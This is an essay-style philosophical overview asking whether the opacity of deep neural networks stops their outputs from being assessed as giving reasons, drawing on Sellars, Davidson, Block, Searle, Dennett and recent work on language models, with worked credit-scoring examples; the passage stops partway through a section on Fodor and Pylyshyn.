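# Does the opacity of deep neural networks prevent their outputs from being assessed as reasons-giving?

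## What neural networks, opacity and giving reasons are

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many layers of simple calculating units. Programmers choose how many units there are and how they connect, but an automatic procedure called training sets the strength, or weight, of each connection, so programmers do not write the rules that turn an input into an output. Networks of this kind sort photographs, score loan applications and, in the form of large language models, write text. The larger ones contain so many weights that nobody can follow how a particular output came about. Some philosophers hold that this prevents anyone from treating the output as giving a reason for anything, while others reply that people assess one another's reasons every day without examining one another's brains.

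### A network small enough to follow

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two numbers, income (a) and existing debts (b), each on a scale from 0 to 1. One applicant has an income of 0.6 and debts of 0.5. The lender's network has two units in a middle layer, which engineers call hidden because it is neither input nor output, and a single output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies the two inputs by its weights, adds up the results, and puts zero in place of a negative total:

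- hidden unit one: max(0, 2a − b) = max(0, 1.2 − 0.5) = 0.7
- hidden unit two: max(0, −a + 2b) = max(0, −0.6 + 1.0) = 0.4

The output unit combines these two values using its own weights: 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.65. The lender approves anyone who scores above 0.5, so the answer is "approve".

A network this small is easy to understand. When both hidden units are above zero, the two layers of arithmetic reduce to one formula, 4a − 3.5b. If the same applicant had debts of 0.55, her score would drop to 0.475 and the answer would be "refuse". A loan officer could correctly tell her that her debts were a little too high for her income. When one of the hidden units falls to zero, the formula becomes 3a − 1.5b for people whose debts are less than half their income figure, and a − 2b for people whose debts are more than twice it. In all three formulas, income raises the score and debts lower it, and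 together the formulas cover every possible applicant.

The weights in this example were picked by hand, but a working network gets its weights through training. A training program starts from random weights and runs the network on past applications whose outcome the lender already knows. It measures how far each output was from the known outcome, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. The procedure only reduces error, and it does not require a hidden unit to stand for something a loan officer would recognise, such as debts relative to income.

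### Lucie and the credit scorer

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever invented a larger example, a credit scorer with ten layers of 128 units. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, there are 128 × 128 = 16,384 connections between each pair of adjacent layers, and 147,456 across all nine pairs. This is still a very small network by present standards. In their example, a bank refuses credit to an applicant called Lucie because of the scorer's output, and she wants to know why.

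The bank can show her the data it holds on her, all the weights, and the value each unit took when the network processed her application. She could check every multiplication, find no mistake, and still not know why the bank refused her. She would not have a short sentence connecting her finances with the result, as the applicant did with the small network.

Collapsing the layers does not help much either. If the scorer's units work like those of the small network, each of the 1,280 units is either at zero or above it, and every combination of these states has its own formula. The small network had three such formulas. For the large one, the number of conceivable combinations has 386 digits, although only a fraction of them could ever occur. Someone could compute the formula that holds for Lucie, and it would show how slight changes in her figures would move her score. But it would apply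 only to her and to very similar applicants, and it would not show whether the pattern in it has anything to do with repaying a loan.

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, or cannot put that process in terms they understand. Opacity is different from secrecy. A company can keep a very simple formula secret, and the system Lucie's bank uses is opaque even though the bank has hidden nothing from her. Opacity also affects the people who build the systems. Segessenmann et al. (2023) describe deep learning models as "incomprehensible to humans", and report that getting one to work takes so much trial and error that some have labelled the process alchemy. Philosophers have distinguished several things about a network that may be opaque, which a later section explains, but this definition is enough to state the dispute.

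### Normative, motivating and stated reasons

Lucie could mean several different things when she asks for the reason. Most philosophers who write on the subject distinguish a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action or a belief, from a motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which somebody in fact acted or believed. A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) shows how the two can differ. A man hoovers his house early in the morning. The house needs hoovering today and he will have no time later, which together are a normative reason to do it now. The noise will disturb a considerate neighbour, which is a normative reason against. It will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and the man likes that idea. He may know that he is short of time and still hoover only to annoy the inconsiderate neighbour, in which case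 his motivating reason is that the noise will annoy that neighbour.

The inconsiderate neighbour then bangs on the door and asks the man what he thinks he is doing, and the man answers that he won't have time to hoover later. This is his stated reason. It is true and counts in favour of hoovering early, but it isn't why he did it.

The reason a person gives for an action can differ from the one that motivated it, even when the person is being honest. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a vain man chooses a certain shop because it has a mirror. It never consciously occurs to him that this is his reason. If asked why he goes there, he may sincerely talk about the prices.

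Both examples concern actions, while a credit scorer's output bears first on a belief, namely that Lucie is a poor risk. This makes little difference here because, according to the 2016 entry, counting in favour seems to be the same relation for actions, beliefs and feelings.

Other explanations of what people do don't mention anyone's reasons. Someone may speak angrily because he has slept badly, or behave in a certain way because of his serotonin level. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, such explanations need not compete with explanations by the agent's reasons, since both can be true of the same action. A printout of a network's weights and unit values explains its output in this causal way. It is much less clear whether a network also has anything that counts as a motivating reason. In 2022, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues considered the related question of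 whether and how explanations by reasons could fit AI systems, particularly when a system and the person supervising it disagree.

Unlike the credit scorer, language models produce stated reasons in fluent prose. They write by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a user asks a model why it gave an answer, it generates the explanation in the same way, from a text that now includes its earlier answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends such explanations. It argues that a person explaining why she said something also gives an account at the level of content, not a report of her neurons firing, and that a model's account is correct if it agrees with the facts in the domain under discussion. This is a sensible test of whether the explanation offers a good normative reason, but the man with the hoover would also pass it, because it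 does not test whether the explanation names what produced the answer.

### The space of reasons

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), an essay by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In it, Sellars asks what turns a reliable report into knowledge. For example, someone may have learned to say "This is green" whenever she looks at a green thing in normal light. According to what Sellars calls the "thermometer view", observational knowledge consists only of acquired habits like this one.

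Sellars thinks the account half right. The habit does lend the report authority, because anyone who hears it can infer that something green is in front of the speaker. But he adds a condition he calls decisive, that the speaker must herself recognise this authority. Unlike a thermometer, which is reliable but has no knowledge of its reliability, she has to know that her saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green things in standard conditions.

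Sellars accepts that, under this condition, nobody can know even one simple fact by observation without knowing many other things, including some general truths about which signs are reliable. One might object that this starts a regress, since the speaker would need earlier observations to learn those general truths, and still earlier ones to make those observations. Sellars answers that she only needs to know now, by remembering, that things went a certain way in the past. The habits that led to this knowledge did not have to count as knowledge when she acquired them. So a long history of mere training does not by itself disqualify a speaker, which matters when the speaker is a machine.

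Sellars concludes, in a sentence that later writers quote, that to call a state knowledge is to place it in the logical space of reasons, the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe it empirically.

McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, contrasts explaining something by laws of nature with explaining it by reasons. The first kind of explanation, used in mechanics, shows that something happened as such things regularly do, in conformity with those laws. The second shows that somebody believed or did something because it made sense in the light of her other beliefs and her aims. McDowell explains knowing that something is so as being in a position to state it with a certain entitlement. He also corrects his earlier work, which had made it look as though reasons and natural laws were the only two ways of finding things intelligible.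 He now contrasts explanation by reasons with all other kinds, since biology, for one, may not work like physics.

The small network shows how a justification differs from a causal story. The causal story is that inputs of 0.6 and 0.5 gave the hidden units the values 0.7 and 0.4, which produced an output of 0.65. This would be just as correct if the loan were a terrible idea, and one can object to it only by claiming that something else happened inside the network. A justification would be that this applicant's income comfortably covers her debts and people in that position usually repay, so it is reasonable to lend to her. One can object that the facts do not support this conclusion, for example by asking whether the debts are up to date or whether the pattern holds for people who have just changed jobs. Whoever offered the justification then owes an answer.

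### Three questions about an output

With these distinctions in place, the question whether a network's output "gives a reason" turns out to be three questions:

- Is the output evidence for the person who uses it?
- Is the reason that the system states the one that moved it?
- Does the system itself take part in giving reasons?

Whether Lucie's score is evidence depends largely on the scorer's record. Suppose many people it had marked as bad risks borrowed elsewhere, and most of them failed to repay. The score then gives the bank a reason to think Lucie may not repay, much as a low thermometer reading gives a reason to take a coat. The loan officer needs the record and grounds for thinking that Lucie resembles the people in it, but she does not need to follow the scorer's 147,456 connections. Sellars grants a reliable reporter this kind of authority, in that other people can draw inferences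 from what the reporter says, whatever the reporter understands. Opacity can still do harm, because it makes it harder to tell when a new applicant falls outside the conditions in which the record was built.

Stated reasons raise a different problem, because they may not match the process that produced the output. Suppose the bank adds a program that prints a sentence under each refusal, and Lucie's reads "debts too high". Her debts may be high, and high debts may be a good ground for refusing credit, even if her postcode did most to lower the score. A long record of accurate scores would not reveal this mismatch. Someone has to compare the sentence with the process that led to the refusal, and researchers call the degree of match "faithfulness". Since the comparison requires some access to the process, opacity is a bigger problem for assessing stated reasons than for assessing evidence.

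To take part in giving reasons, a participant must be able to take on commitments, ask others for their reasons, and be held to what it has said. Producing true sentences is not enough. Robert Brandom later developed Sellars's idea into a full account of this social practice. Suppose Lucie points out that the bank's figure for her debts includes a loan she paid off last year. A loan officer who had refused her because of that figure would have to check it, and then either withdraw the refusal or find another reason for it. The scorer, by contrast, will return the same output until somebody changes the input.

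McDowell's discussion of animals helps identify what even a much cleverer system would lack. An animal that runs from a predator responds to something that is in fact a reason to run. He argues that it cannot respond to it *as* a reason, because it would have to step back from its inclination and ask whether it ought to have it. He ties this ability to language. A language model is a harder case than the credit scorer because it produces language and will revise an answer when a user objects. But its words alone do not settle whether it responds to reasons as reasons. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* points out that a speaker who has some grounding for what it says and one who has none can produce exactly the same text.

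These questions can have different answers for the same speaker or device. A thermometer supplies evidence without stating reasons or taking part in anything. The vain man at the shop is wrong about why he went there, but he is still a full participant: a friend who has noticed the mirror can tease him about it and expect a reply. A model might report accurately what produced its answer and still be unable to take responsibility for that answer. So an argument that settles one of these questions needs further premises to settle another.

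### The argument from opacity

The following argument starts from the opacity of neural networks and concludes that nobody can assess their outputs as giving reasons. This reconstruction doesn't use any particular philosopher's wording, and it lists the steps separately to show where people disagree.

1. An output gives a reason only if people can assess it as resting on considerations that support it.
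2. To assess an output in this way, people must know what inside the system produced it.
3. In the case of deep neural networks, nobody can know this.
4. So nobody can assess the outputs of deep neural networks as giving reasons.

Steps 2 and 3 together imply step 4. Step 1 makes the conclusion matter, because if step 1 is also true, the outputs do not give reasons at all.

The dispute is mostly over steps 2 and 3, but step 1 also needs care. If "gives a reason" only means "is evidence for somebody", step 1 is false, because a thermometer reading gives a reason to take a coat and does not rest on considerations. Step 1 is plausible for the kind of reason-giving in which one person tells another why something is so. The argument concerns only this kind, so it does not show that a bank or a hospital may not rely on a network's outputs as evidence.

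The case for step 2 starts from the difference between the considerations that support something and the ones that brought it about. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Lancelot, who campaigns to save the rainforest only because he wants to impress Guinevere. There are excellent reasons to save it, but he doesn't care about them. An onlooker who saw only the campaigning would think the forest's value motivated him, and she would have to learn something about Lancelot to find out that it didn't. Similarly, a score or a paragraph of text may agree with good considerations that played no part in producing it.

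However, it is a further claim that what she has to learn lies *inside* him. She could find out a great deal by watching whether he keeps campaigning once Guinevere has left town, or by asking him hard questions about forests. People commonly judge one another's reasons this way, without examining a brain. Sellars's condition on knowledge likewise concerns what a speaker knows and can say in support of her report, and he doesn't mention the mechanism in her that produces it. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, goes further and argues from Brandom's theory that the extreme complexity of deep networks does not stop systems based on them from counting as rational agents. On his view, a system that can give reasons and ask others for theirs can belong to the space of reasons. Accepting this leaves little need for step 2, and anyone who rejects it has to explain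 what knowing a system's internal workings would add once the system had answered every challenge well.

Step 3 depends on what "know" means. In one sense it is false, because Lucie's bank has every number behind the refusal and so knows exactly what produced it. It becomes plausible if knowing means having an account in terms people understand, such as "her debts are too high for her income". But then step 2 has to use "know" in the same sense, or the argument relies on two different meanings. Whether people can get such an account for a given network, and in how much detail, is partly an empirical matter. Nobody can describe the workings of a human brain in such terms either, and Cappelen and Dever are among those who ask why that should count against a network but not against a loan officer.

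## 1950 to 1981: does it matter what happens inside a machine that answers well?

Long before large neural networks, some philosophers held that a machine's conduct, or the roles its internal states play, settles whether it thinks. Others replied that two machines could answer every question equally well and still differ in whether they have thoughts or reasons, because different things go on inside them. This reply seems to support step 2 of the argument from opacity, the claim that people must know what inside a system produced an output before they can assess the output as resting on reasons. However, the best-known examples offered for the reply support a weaker claim than step 2.

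### The Turing test

The English mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", he wrote, one would have to find it by opinion poll, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game. In the form that became known as the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which of the two it is. Since the judge sees only text, the machine's construction affects the result only through what it types.

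In a passage quoted by the philosopher Ned Block in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Turing took seriously the objection that a machine might think in its own way but fail the imitation game because it does not sound like a person. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play the game well. He thus offered success in the game as sufficient for thinking, without claiming that it was necessary.

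The opposite worry is that a machine might pass the test without thinking. Block's example is Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitates a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code. It searches the user's sentence for key words and ranks them. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picks one of its stock replies about fathers, because "father" ranks above "everybody". If it finds no key word, it may return to an earlier remark about "my boyfriend" or use a reply from a list of last resorts. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thinks it would be silly to decide whether a machine thinks by a test that depends on how gullible its judges are.

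### Functionalism and the organisation of the inside

One form of behaviourism holds that thinking consists in behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways. By the 1960s it faced serious objections. One was that what a desire leads someone to do depends on her other mental states. For example, a woman who wants an ice cream will take the cone in front of her only if she believes that it is ice cream. Another came from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a community of people who feel pain but never show any inclination to wince or complain. If such people are possible, pain cannot be a disposition to behave as people in pain usually do.

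Functionalism, which Putnam did most to launch, keeps the link between mental states and behaviour but adds links among the mental states themselves. On this view, a state is a pain, a belief or a desire because of its functional role, which consists of what causes it, which other states it leads to, and what it makes the creature do. In an introductory essay, Block uses the example of pain, which tends to cause a desire to be rid of it and action that separates the injured part of the body from whatever seems to be injuring it. Nerve cells or something else could play this role.

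Functionalists therefore care about how a thinker's states are organised, not what it is made of. An engineer could build a device that has one button and displays "odd" or "even" depending on how many times someone has pressed it. She could give the device two internal states and make each press switch between them. She could also store a list of twenty entries, "odd, even, odd, even" and so on, and make each press move a pointer one place down the list. For the first twenty presses, nobody watching the displays could tell the two designs apart. A functionalist would still distinguish them, because the two-state device returns to the same state after every second press, while the pointer never returns to an earlier entry.

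On a functionalist view, then, a machine that answers well thinks only if the states behind its answers also cause one another in the right pattern. A neural network's weights determine whether it has such a pattern, but someone can have a complete list of the weights and still not see one. Whether networks have such patterns became a separate dispute in the late 1980s.

### Dennett's chess computer

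The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, set a lower bar. He describes three ways to predict the next move of a chess computer:

- From the physical stance, one traces the flow of energy through the circuits by the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the number of variables makes it hopeless.
- From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part does its job.
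- From the intentional stance, one assumes that the computer has certain information and certain goals, and works out which move would be the most rational for it.

A player who leaves her queen where the computer's knight can take it for nothing can expect to lose it, even if she has never seen the program. Dennett says it is a small step from this kind of prediction to calling the computer's information its beliefs and its goals its desires. He dismisses doubts about whether it "really" has them, because he defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Calling them something else would not change the prediction. People choose a stance for practical reasons, and the same person can treat a computer as an opponent during a match and as wiring when it breaks down.

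Dennett reports that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from the design stance, so a human player's best hope was to treat them rather like intelligent opponents. He therefore recommended the intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by its reasons. The argument from opacity uses much the same fact, that nobody can follow a system's workings, as a reason against treating its outputs as resting on reasons. The cases differ somewhat, because people had written the chess programs and knew what each part was for, whereas nobody knows in advance what the hidden units of a trained network are for. But Dennett's definition does not require such knowledge. He applies the same stance to a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, and to unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet, provided that natural selection has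 shaped them.

He does not claim that the chess computer is a complete model of a mind, and calls its rationality "pinched and artificial". He also denies that storing information is enough to possess it in the relevant sense. A sheikh who owns an encyclopedia in English but cannot read English may in a way possess its information, but not in the way the computer must possess information to choose a move.

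Dennett's test has a weakness when several reasons would lead to the same behaviour. The vain man from the previous section goes to a shop because of its mirror, but says he goes for the prices. As long as the shop stays cheap and keeps its mirror, a friend could predict his visits equally well from either motive. The predictions would differ only if something changed, such as the shop taking the mirror down. Until then, the friend has no ground under Dennett's definition for preferring one motive, yet most people would say that one of them was already the man's real reason.

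### Davidson on the reason someone acted on

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson explained what makes a reason the one an agent really acted on. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not name a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. Part of their case was that reasons justify actions, while ordinary causes, such as a gust of wind, justify nothing. Davidson answered that a reason can both justify and cause an action, so an explanation that shows what the agent saw in favor of the action may also be causal.

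Davidson's positive argument starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, people have many reasons for acting as they did but act on only one of them. Davidson holds that this reason must have caused the action. The man who hoovers early is short of time and also wants to annoy his neighbour. Both considerations fit what he does, but on Davidson's account he acted on the one that caused him to switch on the machine. University lecture notes titled *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* describe the main argument as the claim that there is no real alternative, so anyone who rejects his account has to find some other difference between the two considerations. *Davidson on intentional causation* (Marras, 1999) describes Davidson's paper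 as something of a breakthrough in an old controversy, and says it went against the prevailing view among followers of Ryle and Wittgenstein.

Davidson was writing about agents with beliefs and desires, and a credit scorer probably has neither. But his condition has a clear counterpart for the explanation "debts too high" under Lucie's refusal. Her debts are the reason for the refusal only if they caused it. Whether a stated reason produced the decision is therefore a causal question, and nobody can answer it merely by judging how good the reason is.

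This gives step 2 some support where stated reasons are concerned, but less than it might seem, because we can sometimes find a cause without following a mechanism. Davidson himself denied that strict laws connect mental states with physical ones, so on his view no neuroscientist could use such a law to deduce the hooverer's motive from his brain state. The hooverer's friends may still know the motive perfectly well. Similarly, the bank could rerun the scorer with only the debts lowered, and then with only the postcode changed. If only the new postcode turned the refusal into an approval, the printed sentence would be wrong, and the bank would have learned this without tracing any of the scorer's connections. Such a test shows which inputs mattered in one case, but not how the scorer combined them. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

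### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding. His immediate target was work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers no, as a person would, although the story doesn't mention it. It draws on a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

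Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols across the batches purely by their shapes, and which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he still has no idea what any of the symbols mean. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those. Searle concludes that a program cannot be sufficient for understanding, because he could carry out any program and still understand nothing.

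The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders grant that the man in the room understands no Chinese, but say that he is only part of a system, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands the story. Searle answers by letting the man memorise everything and do the calculations in his head, outside the room. The system is now part of him, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that there is nothing left that could understand it.

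This answer is not conclusive, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A car is not round, though its wheels are. Searle also considers the suggestion that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. He objects that they aren't remotely alike, since the English subsystem knows that the stories are about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". A defender of the systems reply would say that this is what the man knows about the symbols, and that what the subsystem knows is the point in dispute. Searle thinks his opponents are the ones begging the question, because their only evidence that the Chinese subsystem understands is the good answers, and he has challenged the idea that good answers are enough.

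Whoever is right, opacity plays no part in the example. The man can read every rule, and in the memorised version he has the entire system in his head. Searle also says that it doesn't matter which formal rules the man follows. If Searle's argument succeeds, it applies as much to the lender's two-unit network, which anyone can follow with a pencil, as to a language model. In his view, a program lacks the causal powers of a brain. He takes it to be an empirical fact that certain brain processes are enough to produce understanding, whether or not anyone can follow them. Someone who accepts his argument already has a reason to deny that networks understand anything, and doesn't need to add that nobody can follow how they work.

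### Block's look-up machine

In 1981 Block set out to show, with a single counterexample, that good conversation is not sufficient for intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason. He first revised the Turing test to give his opponents their best case. He dropped the fallible judge and took as his target the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. This version survives the standard objections to behaviourism, because a paralysed person still has the capacity, and so does someone who pretends to be stupid. It is also hard to see how anything unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent.

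Block then described a machine that could. A very large team of programmers lists every possible conversation that two parties could type within an hour and in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To keep these contributions consistent, the programmers might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the list on tape and works like this:

1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
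2. The machine finds all stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its next sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and continues in the same way.

The machine answers sensibly whatever the interrogator types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer had already thought of that pun for that conversation. Block compares the machine with a man called Jones who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black in one game and white in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Anyone who learns of his method stops treating the games as evidence that he plays well.

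Block adds that the machine would be no cleverer if its tapes had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers. His objection is that the machine does so little processing between a question and its answer. He defends a view he calls psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it.

Block answers the objection that a question about this week's news would expose the machine. He says that a person can be intelligent without knowing any news, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his diagnosis and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its processes. To use this argument against Block's example, a critic has to find something wrong with the machine's conduct even though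 all of its replies are, by stipulation, sensible.

### How many conversations there are

It is easy to work out that nobody could build the machine in the actual universe. Suppose that English has 20,000 words and that a conversation runs to 1,000 words in all. If any word could follow any other, the number of possible strings would be

20,000^1000 = 2^1000 × 10^4000 ≈ 10^4301,

which is a 1 followed by 4,301 zeros. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. But even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^1000 conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so if every atom could store a whole conversation, the tape would hold only one in 10^920 of them.

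Block made a similar estimate. He assumed 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10^1500 conversations. His figure allows fewer than six choices per word but covers twice as many words. He also described a smaller version, a branching tree that stores only one reply to each remark. If the interrogator types half of the words in the 1,000-word example and has ten choices for each, the tree contains 10^500 conversations, which is still far too many.

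Block did not think it mattered whether the machine could actually be built, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely conceivable machine can refute such a claim. He also imagined a universe where matter is infinitely divisible and the machine's tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head.

Unlike Block's machine, trained networks have to physically exist, so they have a limited number of weights and a limited amount of training text. Developers often train large models on trillions of words. With ten sensible choices for each word, a conversation can go ten trillion ways after thirteen words, so an ordinary exchange soon departs from anything in the training text. No network can contain a complete table of conversations, so one that answers sensibly over a wide range of them must compute its replies from something far more compact.

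But the arithmetic rules out only pure storage. It leaves open other shallow methods, so it doesn't show that a network thinks. A pocket calculator adds numbers nobody has added before, and it doesn't look up the sums in a table. Weizenbaum's psychiatrist isn't a table either, since it can reply to any sentence someone types, yet Block considers it totally without intelligence. He also suggests that a program combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored in long tests and stop paying attention.

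### The right kind of inside

If Block is right, what happens inside a machine matters. Yet his own machine is very easy to understand. Someone could explain in a minute how it works, and could trace any reply to the string it came from. According to Block, it lacks a certain "richness" of processing. That failure has nothing to do with opacity, since a system could have this richness whether or not anyone could follow its processing.

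Block also does not require a thinker to work the way humans do. He imagines that people meet Martians, learn their languages, trade with them and enjoy their films, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles. He writes that it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that Martians are not intelligent. Psychologism excludes at least one kind of processing but allows many others.

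Even Dennett moved partway towards this position in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, which look-up does not. Block replied that this amendment concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside. He also thought the amendment was unstable, because some version of his machine might qualify if the method only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and human beings might fail to qualify if the method has to avoid the explosion altogether.

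A defender of step 2 could still try to use Block's example, arguing that if good answers are compatible with mere look-up, nobody who has only the answers can be certain that a system thinks, so people need to know something about its inside. That seems right, but they may need to know very little. The arithmetic rules out a complete table in every trained network without anyone inspecting the weights. Block likewise doesn't require a description of anyone's neurons before denying that humans work like his machine. When an imagined critic asks how he can be sure, he answers that the idea offends common sense and that experiments in cognitive psychology count overwhelmingly against it.

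So Block's example supports a weaker premise than step 2, namely that people need good grounds for thinking that an output came from a suitable kind of processing. They can have such grounds even if they cannot follow the system's individual computations. Opacity still makes these grounds harder to get, because counting alone cannot exclude the shallow methods. Block also cannot say exactly what richness is, which is a difficulty unrelated to opacity. He suggests that it may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more.

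His machine also illustrates Davidson's condition. Suppose it recommends Dickens, the interrogator asks why, and it types that his characters are so funny. This is a good reason to read Dickens, but the humour of the characters played no part in producing the recommendation. The machine typed both the recommendation and the reason because each was the next sentence in a matching string. It could go on giving good reasons for an hour without any of them causing its answers. An engineer would discover this by looking inside the machine. With a deep neural network she would need a less direct method, so opacity is a greater obstacle to assessing stated reasons than to the general question of whether a system thinks.

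### The same arguments applied to language models

Language models have turned these thought experiments into questions about existing machines. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) consider whether such models are Blockheads, as philosophers now call machines like Block's. They conclude that the models are not, at least not literally. Models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that does not occur in the training data.

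A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, doing well on cases similar enough to their training examples and failing on others. There is evidence for this too in a 2023 study, in which models stumbled over variations on the trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The next generation of models may not make the same mistakes, but the general difficulty remains that a correct answer may come from a grasp of the problem or from a superficial pattern that happens to go with correct answers. A wrong answer does not settle the question either, because something unrelated to the ability being tested may have caused it. Block's point about performance therefore applies to systems that people now use.

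Some critics argue that because language models are trained to predict the next token, they do nothing else and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. After this initial stage, developers train most models further for other purposes. More importantly, the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Finding that out requires studying the trained model through controlled tests of its behaviour and experiments on its internal states.

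In one experiment, researchers trained a network of the type used in language models on simple programs in which variables take their values from one another, as in "a = 5, b = a, c = b". Early in training, the network relied on shallow rules of thumb tied to particular contents. Later it developed a general procedure for following the chain back to its start, whichever variables and values the program contained. The researchers established this by altering the network's internal states and observing the effects. Block's view requires this sort of evidence. The result also shows that people can sometimes identify the kind of processing in a network without accounting for all its weights.

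Cappelen and Dever, who invented Lucie's credit scorer, defend a strong version of Dennett's approach. They argue that people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and mean it literally when they say that language models answer questions. On their view, answering presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a model answers is also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it, without examining its mechanism. Other philosophers doubt that models have stable beliefs, because a model's answers can change with the wording of the question.

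The philosopher Pete Wolfendale has criticised those who use arguments like Searle's to dismiss the output of language models as meaningless. Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* that Wolfendale accepts that present models have no beliefs or intentions, but compares their output to rumours. A rumour arises among many people and no single speaker is responsible for it, yet people can interpret it, question it and trace where it came from. On this comparison, a model's output could serve as evidence for its readers even if Searle is right that the program understands nothing.

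Whether language models reason depends partly on what reasoning requires. On a demanding account, which Millière and Buckner take from the philosopher Paul Boghossian, a reasoner has to take her premises to justify her conclusion. This is close to McDowell's idea of responding to a reason as a reason, and they find the case that language models meet this standard somewhat tenuous. Other accounts require only that a system move between representations by general procedures that do not depend on the subject matter. Millière and Buckner find the evidence that models do this increasingly suggestive, though mixed. One study found that language models can form a general circuit for solving syllogisms, but that world knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when a valid conclusion is hard to believe, a kind of mistake people also make.

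## From 1988: can reasons be located inside a network?

Functionalists hold that a thinker's states must cause one another in the right pattern. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists began to model memory and language with small trained networks, and some philosophers doubted that these networks had such states because of how they stored information. A trained network keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights, each of which helps to store many facts, whereas a database keeps each fact in its own place. If no part of the network corresponds to a single belief, no part can be the belief that led to an answer. The argument from opacity is that people cannot know what inside a network produced its output, but these philosophers worried that there might be nothing of the right kind to know.

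### Fodor, Pylyshyn and Smolensky on structured thoughts

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks were poor models of thought. Their argument, which Queloz (2025) sets out in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, relies on a pattern they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, whether or not they believe either. Similarly, anyone who can infer "p" from "p and q" can infer "m" from "m and n". Fodor took systematicity to be an empirical fact, because a mind that could grasp only one of the two thoughts about John and Mary is conceivable, but no such minds seem to exist.

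Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by supposing that people think in symbols, which combine by rules as words do in a sentence. A system with symbols for John, Mary and loving can build both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" from the same parts. A network might not be able to handle both thoughts, since someone might train it to handle only one. A network could also be set up to process symbols, but Queloz notes in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* that Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded this as conceding their point, because the symbols would then explain the systematicity.

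If they were right about symbols, reasons would be easy to locate. A lender's program might contain the sentence "people with high debts rarely repay", and an engineer could check whether the program had read that sentence before it refused Lucie.

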